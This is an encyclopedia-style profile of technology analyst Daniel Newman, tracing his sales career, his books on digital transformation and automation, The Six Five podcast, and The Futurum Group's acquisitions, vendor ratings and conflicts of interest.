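# Daniel Newman: career, companies and commentary of the Futurum Group's chief executive

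## Education, technology sales and the first companies, to 2015

Daniel Newman is an American technology analyst and the chief executive of The Futurum Group, a research, analysis and media company in Austin, Texas. He co-founded and co-hosts The Six Five, a media business that covers the technology industry. He spent more than a decade selling audio-visual equipment, running a company that installed it, and then marketing other technology companies before he set up his first analyst firm in 2016.

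### What an industry analyst does

An industry analyst studies a technology market and advises the companies that buy or sell in it. Analysts estimate a market's size and direction, compare competing products and publish reports. They also spend a good deal of time talking privately with vendors, the companies that sell technology. An equity analyst may cover some of the same companies, but judges whether their shares are worth buying. An industry analyst can therefore work for years on a market where hardly any firms are publicly traded. Some people move between the two jobs. Gideon Gartner, for example, was a financial analyst before he launched the Gartner Group in 1979. It is now one of the best-known industry analyst firms.

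Analyst firms earn money from both buyers and vendors of technology. Buyers subscribe to research or pay for advice before a large purchase. Vendors pay for the same things, and also for speeches, consulting and commissioned research, meaning reports produced with or for a paying company. Many analyst firms rely heavily on vendors' money, so the companies they study are often also their clients. A few have tried to limit this conflict of interest. Burton, a research firm that Gartner later bought, capped vendor money at 20% of its revenue, and the Real Story Group refuses business from any vendor whose products it evaluates. Vendors employ specialists in analyst relations, who brief analysts, manage dealings with them and try to spend the budget on those with the most influence over buyers.

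Newman's own company sells to vendors in this way. The Futurum Group's *In-fluence*, a web page that combines a film about his career with a pitch for commissioned research, offers clients studies for internal use or for the market. The firm will also promote the market-facing studies through its own media, so that they get "seen, by people and by LLMs" (large language models, the systems behind chatbots). Newman learned publicity before research, and nothing barred him from moving into research because the analyst trade has no common standard for education or professional conduct.

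### Education and teaching

The Org's *Daniel Newman*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, lists Newman as a student at Naperville North, a high school in the Chicago suburbs, from 1995 to 1999. He then attended Truman State University from 1999 to 2001, Northern Illinois University from 2001 to 2003 and North Central College, in Naperville, from 2008 to 2009.

The directory credits him with bachelor's degrees in business administration from Truman State and in marketing from Northern Illinois. The Truman State degree is doubtful, because an American bachelor's degree normally takes four years and his time at the two universities adds up to exactly four, as it would if he had transferred halfway through. Newman claimed only the marketing degree in the biography he published on his website in about 2014, which AbeBooks' *Daniel L. Newman* reproduces, and in the one on Social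 Media Today's *Daniel Newman*. He probably began at Truman State and graduated only from Northern Illinois.

His MBA from North Central College was an executive MBA, a format for people already in management jobs. He dated it 2008, a year before the directory's end date. He also taught undergraduate and graduate courses in strategy, marketing and management at the college as an adjunct (part-time) professor. His biographies do not give dates for the teaching, but his publisher was already advertising "a professorship" in December 2012, and he still described himself as an adjunct there in about 2014.

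### From selling audio equipment to United Visual

In an interview for the website Irish Tech News in about 2016, Newman told Simon Cocking, "I was actually a musician and a DJ." He sold professional audio equipment to make a living, then moved into selling technology to companies and rose through promotions and changes of employer. He did not name any employer from his time selling audio equipment.

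Newman's earliest job with a known date was at United Visual, a firm in the Chicago suburbs that designed and installed projectors, videoconferencing and similar equipment for offices and classrooms. He worked there between 2004 and 2005, according to Sound & Video Contractor's *United Visual Appoints COO, Welcomes Back Colleague*, a trade notice from about 2009. From 2005 to 2008 he worked at AMX, which makes the control systems for such rooms, and led commercial and residential sales in 13 states as director for the Midwest. United Visual sold AMX products by 2010 at the latest, so he had seen the same trade as both a reseller and a vendor.

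In 2008 he became senior vice president of Atomoo, a young company in Evanston, Illinois, that monitored and managed home and small-business networks remotely. Atomoo left finding customers to installers, who, according to Residential Systems, would sell its monitoring to their own clients as a recurring service plan and so have a steady income after the equipment was in. SDM's *Atomoo Provides New Revenue Opportunity for Security Integrators* (2009) recorded the company's move into home security in April 2009. Newman had probably left by about then. In 2013 and 2014 he was still speaking at installers' conferences about cloud services and recurring revenue.

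He returned to United Visual as vice president for sales and business development. The same notice announced that Robert C. Carlson, who had worked there for 36 years, would take the new post of chief operating officer, run the company from day to day and report directly to the board. According to Newman's own biography, he became chief executive at 28 and held the post from 2009 to 2011, so he must have been promoted quickly. The age is plausible, since someone who left secondary school in 1999 would have been 28 in about 2009.

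His figures for the company are harder to match to other sources. SCN, a magazine for audio-visual installers, ranks the largest firms in the United States and Canada each year, using numbers that the firms volunteer. United Visual appears in *SCN Top 50* (Nelson, 2010) and in the following year's list (SCN, 2011).

| | Newman's biography | Nelson, 2010 list | SCN, 2011 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | over $26m at its peak | $24.5m (for 2009) | $22.5m (for 2010) |
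| Revenue from installations | not given | $20.8m (for 2009) | $17.5m (for 2010) |
| Forecast of total revenue | not given | $26m (for 2010) | $20m (for 2011) |
| Staff | over 100 | 85 full-time | 72 full-time |
| Age of the company | 67 years | 61 years | 62 years |
| Rank | not given | 32nd | 42nd |

The $26m in the biography is close to what United Visual expected to earn in 2010, a forecast it missed by $3.5m. Newman's wording allows other readings, because the "peak" could have come before he took over and the 100 employees could include part-timers. But his claim to have run a company of over 100 people, which he repeated to Cocking, does not match the full-time numbers in either list. The company's stated age does not match the lists either.

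United Visual shrank while he was in charge. Revenue fell by about 8% from 2009 to 2010, and the full-time staff went from 85 to 72 between the two lists. It is unclear how much of this was his doing. He had taken over in the aftermath of a recession, the chief operating officer answered to the board, and competitors' results varied widely. AVI-SPL, the largest, grew from $421.9m to $506m, while Alpha Video & Audio in Minnesota dropped from $36.5m to $27m. By Newman's account, the National Systems Contractors Association put him on a list of rising figures in 2010, and InfoComm, another trade body, chose him for its "Infocomm 100" in 2011.

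rAVe Pubs' undated report *Conference Technologies Buys United Visual* describes how a St. Louis competitor bought United Visual's assets and hired its key staff to enter the Chicago market. SCN still listed United Visual as a separate firm in 2011, so the sale probably came after Newman had left.

When Cocking asked Newman about his "big wins", he included an equity stake in a start-up that failed, followed by a job as chief executive of a company that needed a turnaround. "I learned so much," he said. He named neither company. They may have been Atomoo and United Visual, which fit the order, and United Visual's falling revenue is consistent with a turnaround. But this is a guess, because his biographies mention neither a stake in Atomoo nor what became of the company.

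### EC3 and the move out of technology management

After United Visual, he worked for a national distributor of telepresence (high-end videoconferencing) products made by the networking company Cisco. According to the career list in his 2014 biography, he was executive vice president, and launched and presided over two divisions, EOS and EC3, that sold managed services over the internet. The opening paragraph of the same biography calls him "co-founder and CEO of EC3", which it describes as a fast-growing provider of hosted IT and communication services, and does not mention a parent company. Both could be true if the division became a separate company, or if he used the larger title for the same job. He gave no dates for EC3, but it falls between his departure from United Visual in 2011 and the start of his own consultancy, which he was running by 2014.

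He later described this period as "12 years of running technology companies" in *Daniel Newman*, a biography for the internet radio network VoiceAmerica. This overstates his experience, since he was a student at Northern Illinois twelve years before 2014 and his first known post at the head of a company came in 2009. It would be more accurate to say that he had worked in technology for twelve years, mostly in sales.

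### The first two books

Marie Street Press published *The Millennial CEO* in December 2012, with a foreword by Chris Westfall. Bookwire's *The Millennial CEO* (2012) gives the subtitle as *Leadership Secrets from a Gen y Perspective*. Part memoir and part management advice, the book describes how Newman, a part-time DJ and former college athlete, reached the top job at an old Chicago company before he was 30, and the setbacks he had along the way. He draws lessons for leaders of his generation and for anyone who manages them. The blurb on the bookseller Past Forward's page for the paperback, *The Millennial CEO*, also gives United Visual's age as 67 years.

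Newman's second book, *The New Rules of Customer Engagement*, came out in about 2014. *Commercial Integrator*, a magazine for audio-visual installers to which he had contributed since 2010, published it. His biography adds the line "6 Trends Reinventing The Way We Sell", which describes the book's theme. He gave a keynote speech with the book's title at a sales meeting that year. He names no co-author for either book.

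His biographies call *The Millennial CEO* an "Amazon best-selling business book" and later apply the same description to his second book. They cite no list, category or date, so "best-selling" is his own label. But he told Cocking he was proud of having written the first book "even though no one wanted to read it". Counts of his books also vary. A later biography on VoiceAmerica's site, also titled *Daniel Newman*, calls him a "4x author" but names only these two, and by about 2016 he was claiming five.

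### Broadsuite, V3B and Shelly Kramer

Newman's own business began as Broadsuite Consulting, a digital marketing consultancy for entrepreneurs and small and mid-sized companies. *Where Are They Now?* (MacCormack, 2015), an August follow-up on *Commercial Integrator*'s first "40 Under 40" class, reported that Newman had started it "a few years ago" and had recently joined forces with an agency called V3. The combined business was V3 Broadsuite, or V3B, and Newman was its co-chief executive.

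V3 brought Shelly Kramer, a marketing consultant with a much longer record. In an interview for Thinking Bigger's *Shelly DeMotte Kramer*, she recalled that some twenty years earlier, at 34, she had turned down a series of job offers, and the same companies had then hired her as a consultant. She had moved early into internet marketing, where she published, experimented and built a network.

V3B was the partnership's consulting agency and Broadsuite Media Group its media company. Neither partner's biographies give a founding date for the media group, but it was running by about 2016. Newman told Cocking that he was chief executive of Broadsuite Media Group and president of V3B. In about early 2017, Webbiquity, a marketing blog whose author had worked with the group, listed Kramer as chief executive of V3B and president of Broadsuite Media Group. Each therefore seems to have headed one company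 and held the second post in the other. According to the Thinking Bigger account, however, Kramer ran both marketing businesses once Newman had the analyst firm to run.

The Webbiquity post praises Kramer and credits her with bringing its author work for unnamed technology brands. It treats her as V3B's founder, whereas MacCormack had described the agency as Newman's venture. Both accounts could be right, since V3B came from a merger of two consultancies. Kramer and Newman were still working together in 2023, when The Futurum Group described her as its president and chief evangelist.

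### From content marketing to analysis

Much of Newman's work in these years was content marketing, in which a company publishes articles, talks or videos that customers may find useful instead of advertising to them directly. He first did this on his own behalf, and by 2014 he was writing for Forbes, Entrepreneur, the Huffington Post and the technology site CMSWire. He also blogged for two large vendors, IBM and the software company SAP, and from 2013 he was an IBM "influencer" on cloud computing and millennial leadership. His biography does not say whether either company paid him.

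The articles that Social Media Today lists under his name from September 2014 to May 2015 include both plain marketing advice, such as "6 Ways to Turn Your Small Business into a Media Hub", and pieces that an analyst could have written. "Flexible Consumption: What Makes Cloud the Ultimate SMB Play" covers cloud services for small and medium-sized businesses, and "The Emerging MSP as the Valued Business Partner" covers firms that manage other companies' IT. These pieces draw on things he had sold at Atomoo and EC3. He was already commenting on the technology industry in March 2013, when he gave a keynote to audio-visual installers in Jamaica on seven trends transforming it.

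An article by a marketing agency and a report by an analyst firm can serve much the same purpose for a vendor. Both explain a new kind of product to potential buyers, and both are more credible when someone outside the company signs them. An analyst's signature should add more credibility than an agency's, because analysts are supposed to advise buyers impartially, while agencies are known to work for the vendor. Newman already had vendor contacts, outlets for his work and the habit of writing about markets before he had the title of analyst.

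He and Kramer added the title in 2016 with Futurum Research, and kept running the agencies. *Shelly Kramer*, a biography on the site of Webex, Cisco's conferencing business, calls her a founding partner of Futurum and Broadsuite Media Group one of its "sister companies". Network World's *Daniel Newman*, from a few years later, still lists him as both Futurum's principal analyst and the media group's chief executive. When Cocking asked how he balanced his various activities, Newman said, "I try to have most of what I do correlate."

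## Founding Futurum Research, the books with Olivier Blanchard and The Six Five, 2016 to 2021

Newman, Shelly Kramer and Eric Vidal launched Futurum Research in August 2016. All three already held posts in the marketing companies. According to CMS-Connected's *Launching Futurum*, a news item that closely follows the firm's announcement, Vidal was vice-president of Broadsuite Media Group and edited one of its sites, The Marketing Scope. He had earlier helped introduce video and collaboration technology at Cisco and at the conferencing company InterCall. Newman and Kramer became principal analysts and Vidal an adviser. The Digital Transformation People's *Futurum Research*, a supplier directory entry, places the firm in Kansas City, Missouri, and calls it a "boutique". Newman's companies were headquartered in Chicago, according to his early Futurum Research biography, *Daniel Newman, Principal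 Analyst + Founding Partner*.

### Why Newman started an analyst firm

In 2016 the founders promoted Futurum as the only analyst firm that devoted all its research to digital transformation, the business term for rebuilding a company's work and culture around digital technology. Newman said that years of talking to vendors and the media had convinced him there was room for such a firm. Companies were interested in the topic. In a Dell survey quoted by CMS-Connected, 89% of respondents saw digital transformation happening in their industry, but only 27% described their own company as in the middle of one.

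Seven years later he gave a different reason, telling ARInsights, a company that serves analyst relations staff, that he had expected the whole analyst business to change. Buyers were looking for information in new places and dealing with sellers on more equal terms. Influence had spread to pundits, professors and other individuals with a following, and anyone could build a publishing platform. He thought the established firms were slow and left clients unable to tell who was reading the reports they had paid for.

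The two explanations are compatible. He gave the second in hindsight, after the firm had grown, but it matches the founders' background in content marketing.

### Selling research together with publicity

Newman told ARInsights that his method was to hire recognisable people as analysts and then spread their work through social media and other digital channels. When clients published results, bought another company or launched a product, they sought the analysts' advice on how to present the news. Clients also knew that journalists would soon ask the same analysts for an opinion, and wanted them to have the facts right.

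This arrangement is useful to a vendor but awkward for the analyst, who helps shape a company's story and is then asked to judge it in public. Newman said that clients get direct, "no-BS" feedback. That may well be true in private, but it doesn't show that analysts are equally direct in public.

The firm's output mixed the two kinds of work. In June 2021 Futurum published comment on Adobe's results alongside a webcast in which Newman interviewed Ian Pratt, the head of security for HP's personal computer business. A year later it produced a brief on sales software, *Sales Teams Need a Transformation, Microsoft is Ready to Deliver*, "in partnership with Microsoft", the usual label for commissioned research. Readers could see from the label that Microsoft was involved, but the title reads like an advertisement. According to Futurum's *Featured Person* page, Newman presented the findings together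 with Microsoft's new plans for sales software in the week that Microsoft announced the plans.

His articles elsewhere carried a more general disclosure. The author note in VentureBeat's *Daniel Newman, Futurum Research* stated that the firm researches, advises or consults for technology companies and held no shares in any company cited. It named no clients, so readers could not tell whether a particular article was about one.

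### Olivier Blanchard and the books

Olivier Blanchard, a French-born marketing consultant, joined the firm as a senior analyst and became Newman's regular co-author. He had spent 15 years in marketing management by 2011, according to the biography in his book *Social Media ROI*, a guide to managing and measuring companies' use of social media. At the time he ran a brand consultancy, BrandBuilder Marketing, and a business that trained executives in social media. The Federalist Society's *Olivier Blanchard*, a speaker's biography from his time as a senior analyst, also lists experience in product innovation and in helping organisations adopt new technology. He later became Futurum's research director for AI devices and the chips inside them, and was still publishing there in November 2026, according to Futurum's *Olivier Blanchard* page.

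The counts of books in Newman's biographies eventually rose to seven, and there are seven known titles.

| Title | Co-author | Publisher | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Millennial CEO* | none | Marie Street Press | December 2012 |
| *The New Rules of Customer Engagement* | none named | *Commercial Integrator* | about 2014 |
| *Evolve: Marketing As We Know It Is Doomed* | Hessie Jones | unknown | before *Building Dragons* |
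| *The Ultimate Field Guide to Digital Program Management* | Olivier Blanchard | unknown | before *Building Dragons* |
| *Building Dragons* | Olivier Blanchard | Broadsuite | 22 April 2016 |
| *Futureproof* | Olivier Blanchard | Broadsuite | 2 September 2017 |
| *Human/Machine* | Olivier Blanchard | Kogan Page | 3 July 2019 |

The evidence for two of them is thin. A customer review on the shopping site Desertcart mentions *Evolve*, and the publisher's blurb for *Building Dragons* mentions the *Field Guide*. But the list fits the counts, with four books before *Building Dragons*, five after it and seven from 2019. The author note on Kogan Page's web page for the last book, Newman and Blanchard's *Human Machine*, still credits him with five best-sellers. Kogan Page probably copied the note from an old biography.

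Newman and Blanchard in effect self-published *Building Dragons* (2016) and *Futureproof* (2017), since the publisher, Broadsuite, was Newman's own company. In a guest post about *Building Dragons* for the business writer Brian Solis, Newman recalled that they had set out to write about technology but found after ten chapters that they had hardly mentioned it and had written about how companies change. Investors at the time were chasing "unicorns", start-ups valued at a billion dollars before they had a proven business plan. Newman and Blanchard preferred "dragons", established companies that keep a start-up's habits and drop old products before the market forces them to. Some dragons, such as Netflix and BMW, keep adapting within one market. Others, such as Samsung and Google's parent company Alphabet, grow new businesses inside the old one. Newman and Blanchard chose companies that had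 already succeeded, so their examples illustrate the theory but do not test it.

*Futureproof* turned the same concern into a method with seven "pillars", including people, culture, leadership and technology. On its page for the book, Futurum also invites readers to arrange a conversation with Newman, which suggests that the book was meant to attract consulting work as well as readers.

### *Human/Machine*

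The third book, *Human/Machine*, came from an outside publisher and had a broader subject. Newman and Blanchard wrote it to answer whether a machine will take the reader's job. In the first chapter, excerpted on Perlego, they describe how tools from sticks to steam engines have long extended what people could do. Until recently, a person still had to decide when to switch a machine on, adjust it or repair it. Some machines now make those decisions themselves, and Newman and Blanchard call these "helpers". They conclude that automation threatens jobs only if someone designs it to replace people and it can do so. Other automation "augments" workers, making them more productive.

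Newman and Blanchard's own figures weaken this inference. Agriculture's share of American employment fell from roughly 60% in 1850 to under 5% in 1970, and most of the machines that did the farm work were tools by any definition. A tool that lets one accountant do the work of two can put the second out of a job, whatever its designer intended. They come close to conceding this in *How to Prepare for Human-Machine Partnerships at Work*, an extract from the book, published in November 2019. It advises accountants to use automation to improve their work, or to do more of it "without hiring new staff".

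Blanchard told the blogger Skip Prichard, in *The Future of Our Partnership With Machines*, that automation usually takes over tasks, so a job made up of many different tasks is harder to automate. A fry cook, who repeats a few tasks, is easier to replace than a chef, who runs a whole kitchen and does hundreds of things, many of them at once. On this reasoning, Newman and Blanchard expected manufacturing, repetitive office work, accounting, customer service and financial services to be among the most exposed. Their book opens by denying a "jobs apocalypse", but Moody, a writer on manufacturing, reports in the review *Human/Machine* that they also foresaw the "erosion" of between a third and a half of all manual jobs.

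The advice to workers is to become adaptable and get better at what machines do badly, such as judgement, empathy and leadership. Unless they are specialists, they should learn a little about many technologies. They should also automate the dull parts of their jobs before an employer does. A doctor, for example, could automate appointments and record-keeping and use sensors to monitor patients between visits.

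Blanchard accepted that companies would replace some people. An employer might want to augment everyone but end up with a 70:30 split between augmentation and replacement because that makes financial sense. In his view, it should then retrain the people it displaces for nearby jobs or help them find work elsewhere. He also warned managers against leaving knowledge of automation to the IT department.

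The authors propose that schools separate education from job training. Jati (2020), in *Book Review*, lists their ten points, which include rebuilding education from the ground up and teaching young children to balance digital and analogue tools. Blanchard wanted future leaders to study literature, history and philosophy, and to learn separately how to manage people who work with machines.

*Human/Machine*, published by Kogan Page, offers technology companies a test for their products. "Big Brother" technologies watch people in order to exploit or control them. "Big Mother" technologies are meant to help but intrude, like an app that tells a hotel a guest's preferred room temperature without asking the guest, an example Morris quotes in the book. "Big Butler" technologies serve users on their own terms and protect their privacy, and the book urges companies to build these. Its table of contents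 qualifies the case for designing machines to augment workers with the words "at least for now".

Reviews were mostly favorable. Moody praised the ten-year plan for businesses and the chapter for technology companies, and Morris commended the book's "abundance" of information, though much of his review consists of quotations from it. A reader who received a free copy of Newman and Blanchard's *Human/Machine* (2019) through NetGalley, a site for advance copies, gave it three stars, finding it well researched but repetitive and too full of unexplained terms for its intended audience, the general public. In an Indonesian academic journal, Jati recommended the book to students and also noted the repetition, but several sentences of that assessment match the NetGalley review almost word for word, so the two do not count as separate opinions. The book still drew some academic attention in July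 2024, when Geerts (2024), in *Human/machine*, reviewed it for a Dutch communication journal.

Most of the book's predictions cover the ten years to 2029. One was that voice would replace the keyboard as the main way of giving instructions to machines. In November 2025, Fortune's *Gen Alpha won't ever have to write an email* covered a similar prediction by the London School of Economics and the headset maker Jabra. One expert interviewed for the article expected workers to dictate messages and AI to turn them into text, because an email is quicker to scan than a recording. If that happens, the book will have been right about the decline of typing, though people will still read messages as text.

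Newman's own firm is a small test of the book's idea that machines take over tasks but don't eliminate jobs. By late 2026, Futurum was selling research based partly on voice interviews by an AI, as well as interviews by its analysts. The analysts are still there, as the book would suggest, but Futurum does not disclose whether it now needs fewer interviewers. By 2023, Newman had become less reassuring. He told ARInsights that new work would come from "the elimination of the old work", and wondered whether his analysts should keep writing their own blog posts.

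Newman and Blanchard's boldest prediction was that machines would not surpass people at complex business decisions within 30 years, because they would "always" lack context and critical thinking. This is hard to reconcile with the first chapter, which lists business analysts and financial advisers among the jobs that machines will eventually do better and faster. The prediction runs until 2049, but AI's progress since 2019 has already made "always" look rash.

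### The Forbes and MarketWatch columns

Newman used his Forbes column, which he had begun by 2014, to promote the book's ideas. In a 2020 piece, which his firm republished as *How The Human + Machine Workforce Is Being Accelerated By COVID-19*, he argued that the pandemic was speeding up the spread of "Big Butler" technologies such as chatbots and cleaning robots. He reasoned that if a robot mops the floor at Walmart, the staff have more time to restock shelves and help customers, but he did not consider that Walmart might employ fewer staff.

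He also wrote for the financial news site MarketWatch, where The Org lists him as a "non-employee Opinion Columnist". His biographies don't say when. His publisher's 2019 author note lists Forbes, Entrepreneur and the Huffington Post but not MarketWatch, while ARInsights described him as a frequent presence there in 2023, so he probably started between those years. Some analyst relations staff had told him that a person who writes for Forbes or talks to the press is not really an analyst, but he thought they had not updated their views since 2010.

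### Patrick Moorhead and The Six Five

Newman met Patrick Moorhead in 2014, when both were hosts at Dell World, Dell's customer conference. Moorhead had spent 15 years as an executive at technology companies before founding the analyst firm Moor Insights & Strategy. By Newman's account, they had a beer together at the end of the event and found that they both wanted to use digital media to upset the traditional analyst business. Moorhead became an adviser to Futurum Research at its launch in 2016, although his own firm was a potential competitor. He said at the time that the two firms' research areas were "complementary".

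Newman and Moorhead started a podcast, The Six Five, in 2019. They modeled it on a show on the sports channel ESPN that scored people's answers to questions. They never got the scoring to work, but they kept the brisk structure and discussed six topics for five minutes each, which gave the show its name. They analyzed news that others had reported.

The pandemic turned the podcast into a business. In March 2020 the hosts offered sponsorships for ten episodes, which Newman told ARInsights sold within an hour. He did not give prices or name the sponsors, but he said the sale showed how keen "our customers" were to work with them, so at least some of the buyers were probably already clients of the two firms. The quick sale is therefore better evidence of the hosts' standing with vendors than of the size of their audience.

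The first Six Five Summit, an online conference, took place later that year. Its keynote speaker was Michael Dell, founder of the company at whose event Newman and Moorhead had met. The two also began a series called "On the Road", for which they record interviews in exhibitors' booths at trade events. They own the business as a joint venture and have kept their analyst firms separate.

The podcast reached its 300th episode in April 2026. Its original length was half an hour, but the episodes listed for that month in Moorhead and Newman's *The Six Five with Patrick Moorhead and Daniel Newman* run for nearly an hour. One segment covers the week's news and another covers company results. In a third, "The Flip", the hosts take opposite sides of a question, which makes the show more like the sports programme they first tried to copy.

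## Building The Futurum Group through acquisitions, 2022 to 2026

Newman built much of The Futurum Group by buying other companies, at least eleven of them between August 2022 and June 2026. The first three did research, most of the next seven worked in media or marketing, and the last surveys technology buyers and sells the results to investors. Futurum did not publish a price for any of them.

| Announced | Business | Main work | What Futurum bought |
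|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Wainhouse Research | research on videoconferencing and other workplace communications | controlling interest |
| January 2023 | Evaluator Group | research on data storage and IT systems | the company |
| January 2023 | Dash Network | research, news and events about customer experience | majority interest |
| May 2023 | Visible Impact | marketing and sales material for vendors | the company |
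| 4 October 2023 | The CTO Advisor | advice, research and podcasts for senior technical staff | brand and business assets |
| 30 October 2023 | Business Podcast Network | more than 200 business podcasts | the company |
| 4 December 2023 | LuccaZara | technology media, led by the presenter Lisa Martin | the company |
| 14 December 2023 | Gestalt IT | the Tech Field Day events | the company |
| February 2024 | Shira Rubinoff's cybersecurity business | podcasts, speaking and advice | brand assets |
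| 17 April 2024 | Techstrong Group | news sites, events and sales leads | the company |
| 27 May 2026 | Aptiviti, parent of Enterprise Technology Research (ETR) | surveys of technology spending | the company |

Outside records of these deals are incomplete. Mergr's *The Futurum Group*, an entry in a database of acquisitions, lists three for 2023, but Futurum made seven that year.

### The research firms and the 2023 reorganisation

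Wainhouse covered an industry Newman knew from his years selling videoconferencing equipment. It also had market data and interactive dashboards, and Futurum Research planned to build similar dashboards for chips, cybersecurity and other markets. Wainhouse's founder, Marc Beattie, kept the remaining shares and stayed on as president.

Evaluator Group added technical expertise to Futurum. Its analysts compared storage products and IT systems against criteria supplied by the people who run them, according to Futurum Group's *Futurum Acquires Technology Analyst Firm Evaluator Group*. Dash Network studied customer experience, meaning how companies treat their customers and what software they use to do it. Its founders, Clint Wheelock and Jonathan Keller, had experience in research and media.

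Newman told ARInsights that some very good research firms were undervalued because influence had shifted to social media. He said Evaluator Group's business model "had aged a little" but its knowledge had not. He planned to promote the acquired firms' work the way he promoted his own analysts' work.

In April 2023 Futurum merged the three firms into one company and dropped their names. Futurum Group set up four units:

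- Futurum Research sold advice, consulting and custom reports.
- Futurum Intelligence sold market studies and dashboards.
- Futurum Labs tested products and turned the results into material that vendors could show to customers.
- Futurum Network published news and analysis, and gave vendors access to its readers.

Newman remained chief executive, and Kramer became president. Beattie took charge of Intelligence, and Russ Fellows from Evaluator Group took charge of Labs. Wheelock became chief research officer and Keller chief revenue officer. The Six Five stayed outside the new structure.

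Gestalt IT's *Terms & Conditions* names the owner of its websites as Broadsuite, LLC, trading as The Futurum Group. Newman therefore seems to have put the analyst business inside Broadsuite, his older marketing company, or renamed Broadsuite after the analyst business.

### Marketing, media and product testing

*Futurum Buys Marketing Firm Visible Impact* (Daily Research News, 2023) reports that Futurum bought the company for an undisclosed sum. Visible Impact helps vendors launch products and equips their sales staff. After the acquisition, Futurum could both assess a product and write the sales pitch for it, and it promised clients sales messages based on its analysts' insights.

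Futurum's next acquisitions brought in people with an audience. Keith Townsend, co-founder of The CTO Advisor, had built his brand partly on research that Intel, Dell and other vendors sponsored, according to Futurum Group (2023). Cory Johnson, a former hedge fund manager and television reporter, ran the Business Podcast Network. Daily Research News' *Tech Advisor Futurum Buys Business Podcast Firm* (2023) reported that he became Futurum's chief market strategist and was to expand its work on technology investing. Lisa Martin joined from LuccaZara to produce and present shows, and Shira Rubinoff was to lead a new cybersecurity practice.

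The Futurum Group gained Tech Field Day by acquiring Gestalt IT, the company that Stephen Foskett founded in 2009 to run it. At these events, vendors pay to demonstrate their technology to a panel of independent experts, who respond on the spot. The group kept Foskett in charge and offered the sponsors its other services, including help with finding customers (Futurum Group, 2023).

Newman wrote in Futurum Group's *Stronger Together* that Techstrong was the company's largest deal up to that point. Techstrong publishes DevOps.com, Security Boulevard and other sites for software and security specialists, and he put its audience at more than 15 million. He described the combined business as "Research Led Demand Generation", where demand generation means finding likely buyers for a vendor. Research attracts readers, what they read suggests what they may soon buy, and the vendor can then approach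 them. Techstrong had the readers and the tools to track their interests, which Futurum's analysts lacked.

Futurum formed its testing lab, Signal65, from the Futurum Labs team and new managers rather than buying it, so part of the lab originated in Evaluator Group. Signal65's president, Ryan Shrout, had spent five years at Intel, according to Futurum Group's *Ryan Shrout*. The lab offers to "showcase material benefits" of its customers' products. Its published results are probably skewed towards favourable findings, because a customer with a weak product has little reason to pay for a public test, though the measurements themselves may well be sound.

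### Who paid for the purchases

Futurum's announcements do not name a lender or an outside investor. The founders of Wainhouse and Dash kept minority stakes, which would have reduced the cash Newman needed at the start. He may have paid for later deals with profits, loans or shares in the group.

By February 2024 the group's chairman was Niccolo de Masi. *Futurum Group's chair on AI being a net job creator* (Estrada, 2024) quotes him from a dinner for finance chiefs. De Masi had run the games company Glu Mobile and served on the boards of six "blank cheque" companies, which raise money on the stock market to buy a private business. He therefore knew about acquisitions, but there is no evidence that he financed Futurum's.

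De Masi's roles at Futurum and IonQ also create a possible conflict of interest. He joined the quantum computing company's board in 2021 and became its chief executive in February 2025, according to London Tech Week's *Niccolo De Masi*. In September 2026 Newman published an article arguing that IonQ's purchase of SkyWater put it in the "top echelon". It is unclear whether de Masi was still Futurum's chairman at the time.

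### Changes at the top

Kramer left within months of becoming president. By 29 November 2023 she was appearing in videos for theCUBE, whose research arm she had joined. Influencer Relations' *Shelly Kramer is May’s Analyst of the Month* confirms the move but gives no reason for it.

The top research job changed hands twice in about sixteen months. Dave Nicholson, a former technology executive at Dell EMC and Oracle, became chief research officer in December 2023. Tiffani Bova, formerly of Gartner and the software company Salesforce, joined as chief strategy and research officer in August 2024, according to Daily Research News' *Futurum Brings In Strategy and Research Chief* (2024). In February 2024 Bill Ruff became chief operating officer, and Deepak Surana and Erik Bethke joined to run products and technology.

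In January 2025, Futurum named Dan O'Brien, who had led analyst relations at IBM, president and chief operating officer (Futurum Group, 2025). Nine months earlier, as a client, he had praised the Techstrong purchase and mentioned "successful engagements" with both companies. O'Brien knows what vendors want from an analyst firm, and his appointment is further evidence that Futurum works closely with them.

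In October 2026 Futurum Group's *Leadership Team* page still listed Newman, O'Brien, Bova, Surana and Bethke in these posts. It listed none of the seven executives Newman appointed alongside himself in April 2023, though some may hold less senior jobs. Foskett, Techstrong's Alan Shimel and Visible Impact's M. Lee Sellers were still running the businesses they had sold. The page listed no one from the three research firms.

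### The Intelligence Platform and Futurum Signal

The Futurum Intelligence Platform is an online service that combines market data, surveys of technology buyers and analysts' research. Customers can ask the platform's AI to compare vendors or prepare a briefing for the board, for example. In 2026 Futurum said the platform contained more than six million data points across 11 areas of technology.

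Futurum Signal, launched in August 2025, rates vendors. Futurum Group's *Futurum Disrupts $90B Industry With Futurum Signal* (2025) explains the method:

1. AI agents collect public information about each vendor, together with data from G2, a website where customers review business software.
2. AI models score the vendor out of ten in five categories: business value, product and technology, strategy, sales execution and fit with partner companies.
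3. Analysts review the scores, which combine into an overall rating. The vendor lands in one of four bands: Aspiring, Established, Leader or Elite.

A vendor rated Elite in all five categories receives a "Future Proof" badge. Futurum does not send vendors the long questionnaires that such ratings often require, which saves them work and gives them less chance to present themselves selectively. But the scores then depend more on vendors' public claims and on which customers choose to write reviews.

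Vendors can also ask about reprints, which let them circulate a report to their own customers. A vendor usually wants one only if it scored well, so Futurum has an incentive to score generously. Older analyst firms also sell reprints and have the same incentive.

By June 2026, Futurum Group was promoting Signal as a forecast of how vendors would perform over the next 6 to 12 months. The first report came out in August 2025, so some forecasts could already be checked, but Futurum's sales page did not include any results.

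### ETR's survey and its use to investors

ETR runs its Technology Spending Intentions Survey every January, April, July and October. The respondents help decide what technology their organisations buy. As Haynes, in *Technology Spending Intentions Survey*, explains, they choose one of five answers about a vendor:

| Answer | What the organisation plans |
|---|---|
| Adoption | to start using the vendor |
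| Increase | to spend at least 6% more |
| Flat | to keep spending within 5% of its present level |
| Decrease | to spend at least 6% less |
| Replacing | to remove the vendor or contain its use |

ETR calculates a "Net Score" from the answers by adding the percentages of respondents who plan to adopt a vendor or spend more on it, then subtracting the percentages who plan to spend less or replace it. Suppose 10% plan to adopt a vendor, 40% to spend more, 35% to keep spending flat, 10% to spend less and 5% to replace it. The Net Score is 50 minus 15, or 35. ETR reads a high score as a sign of rising spending and a low one as a sign of flat or falling spending.

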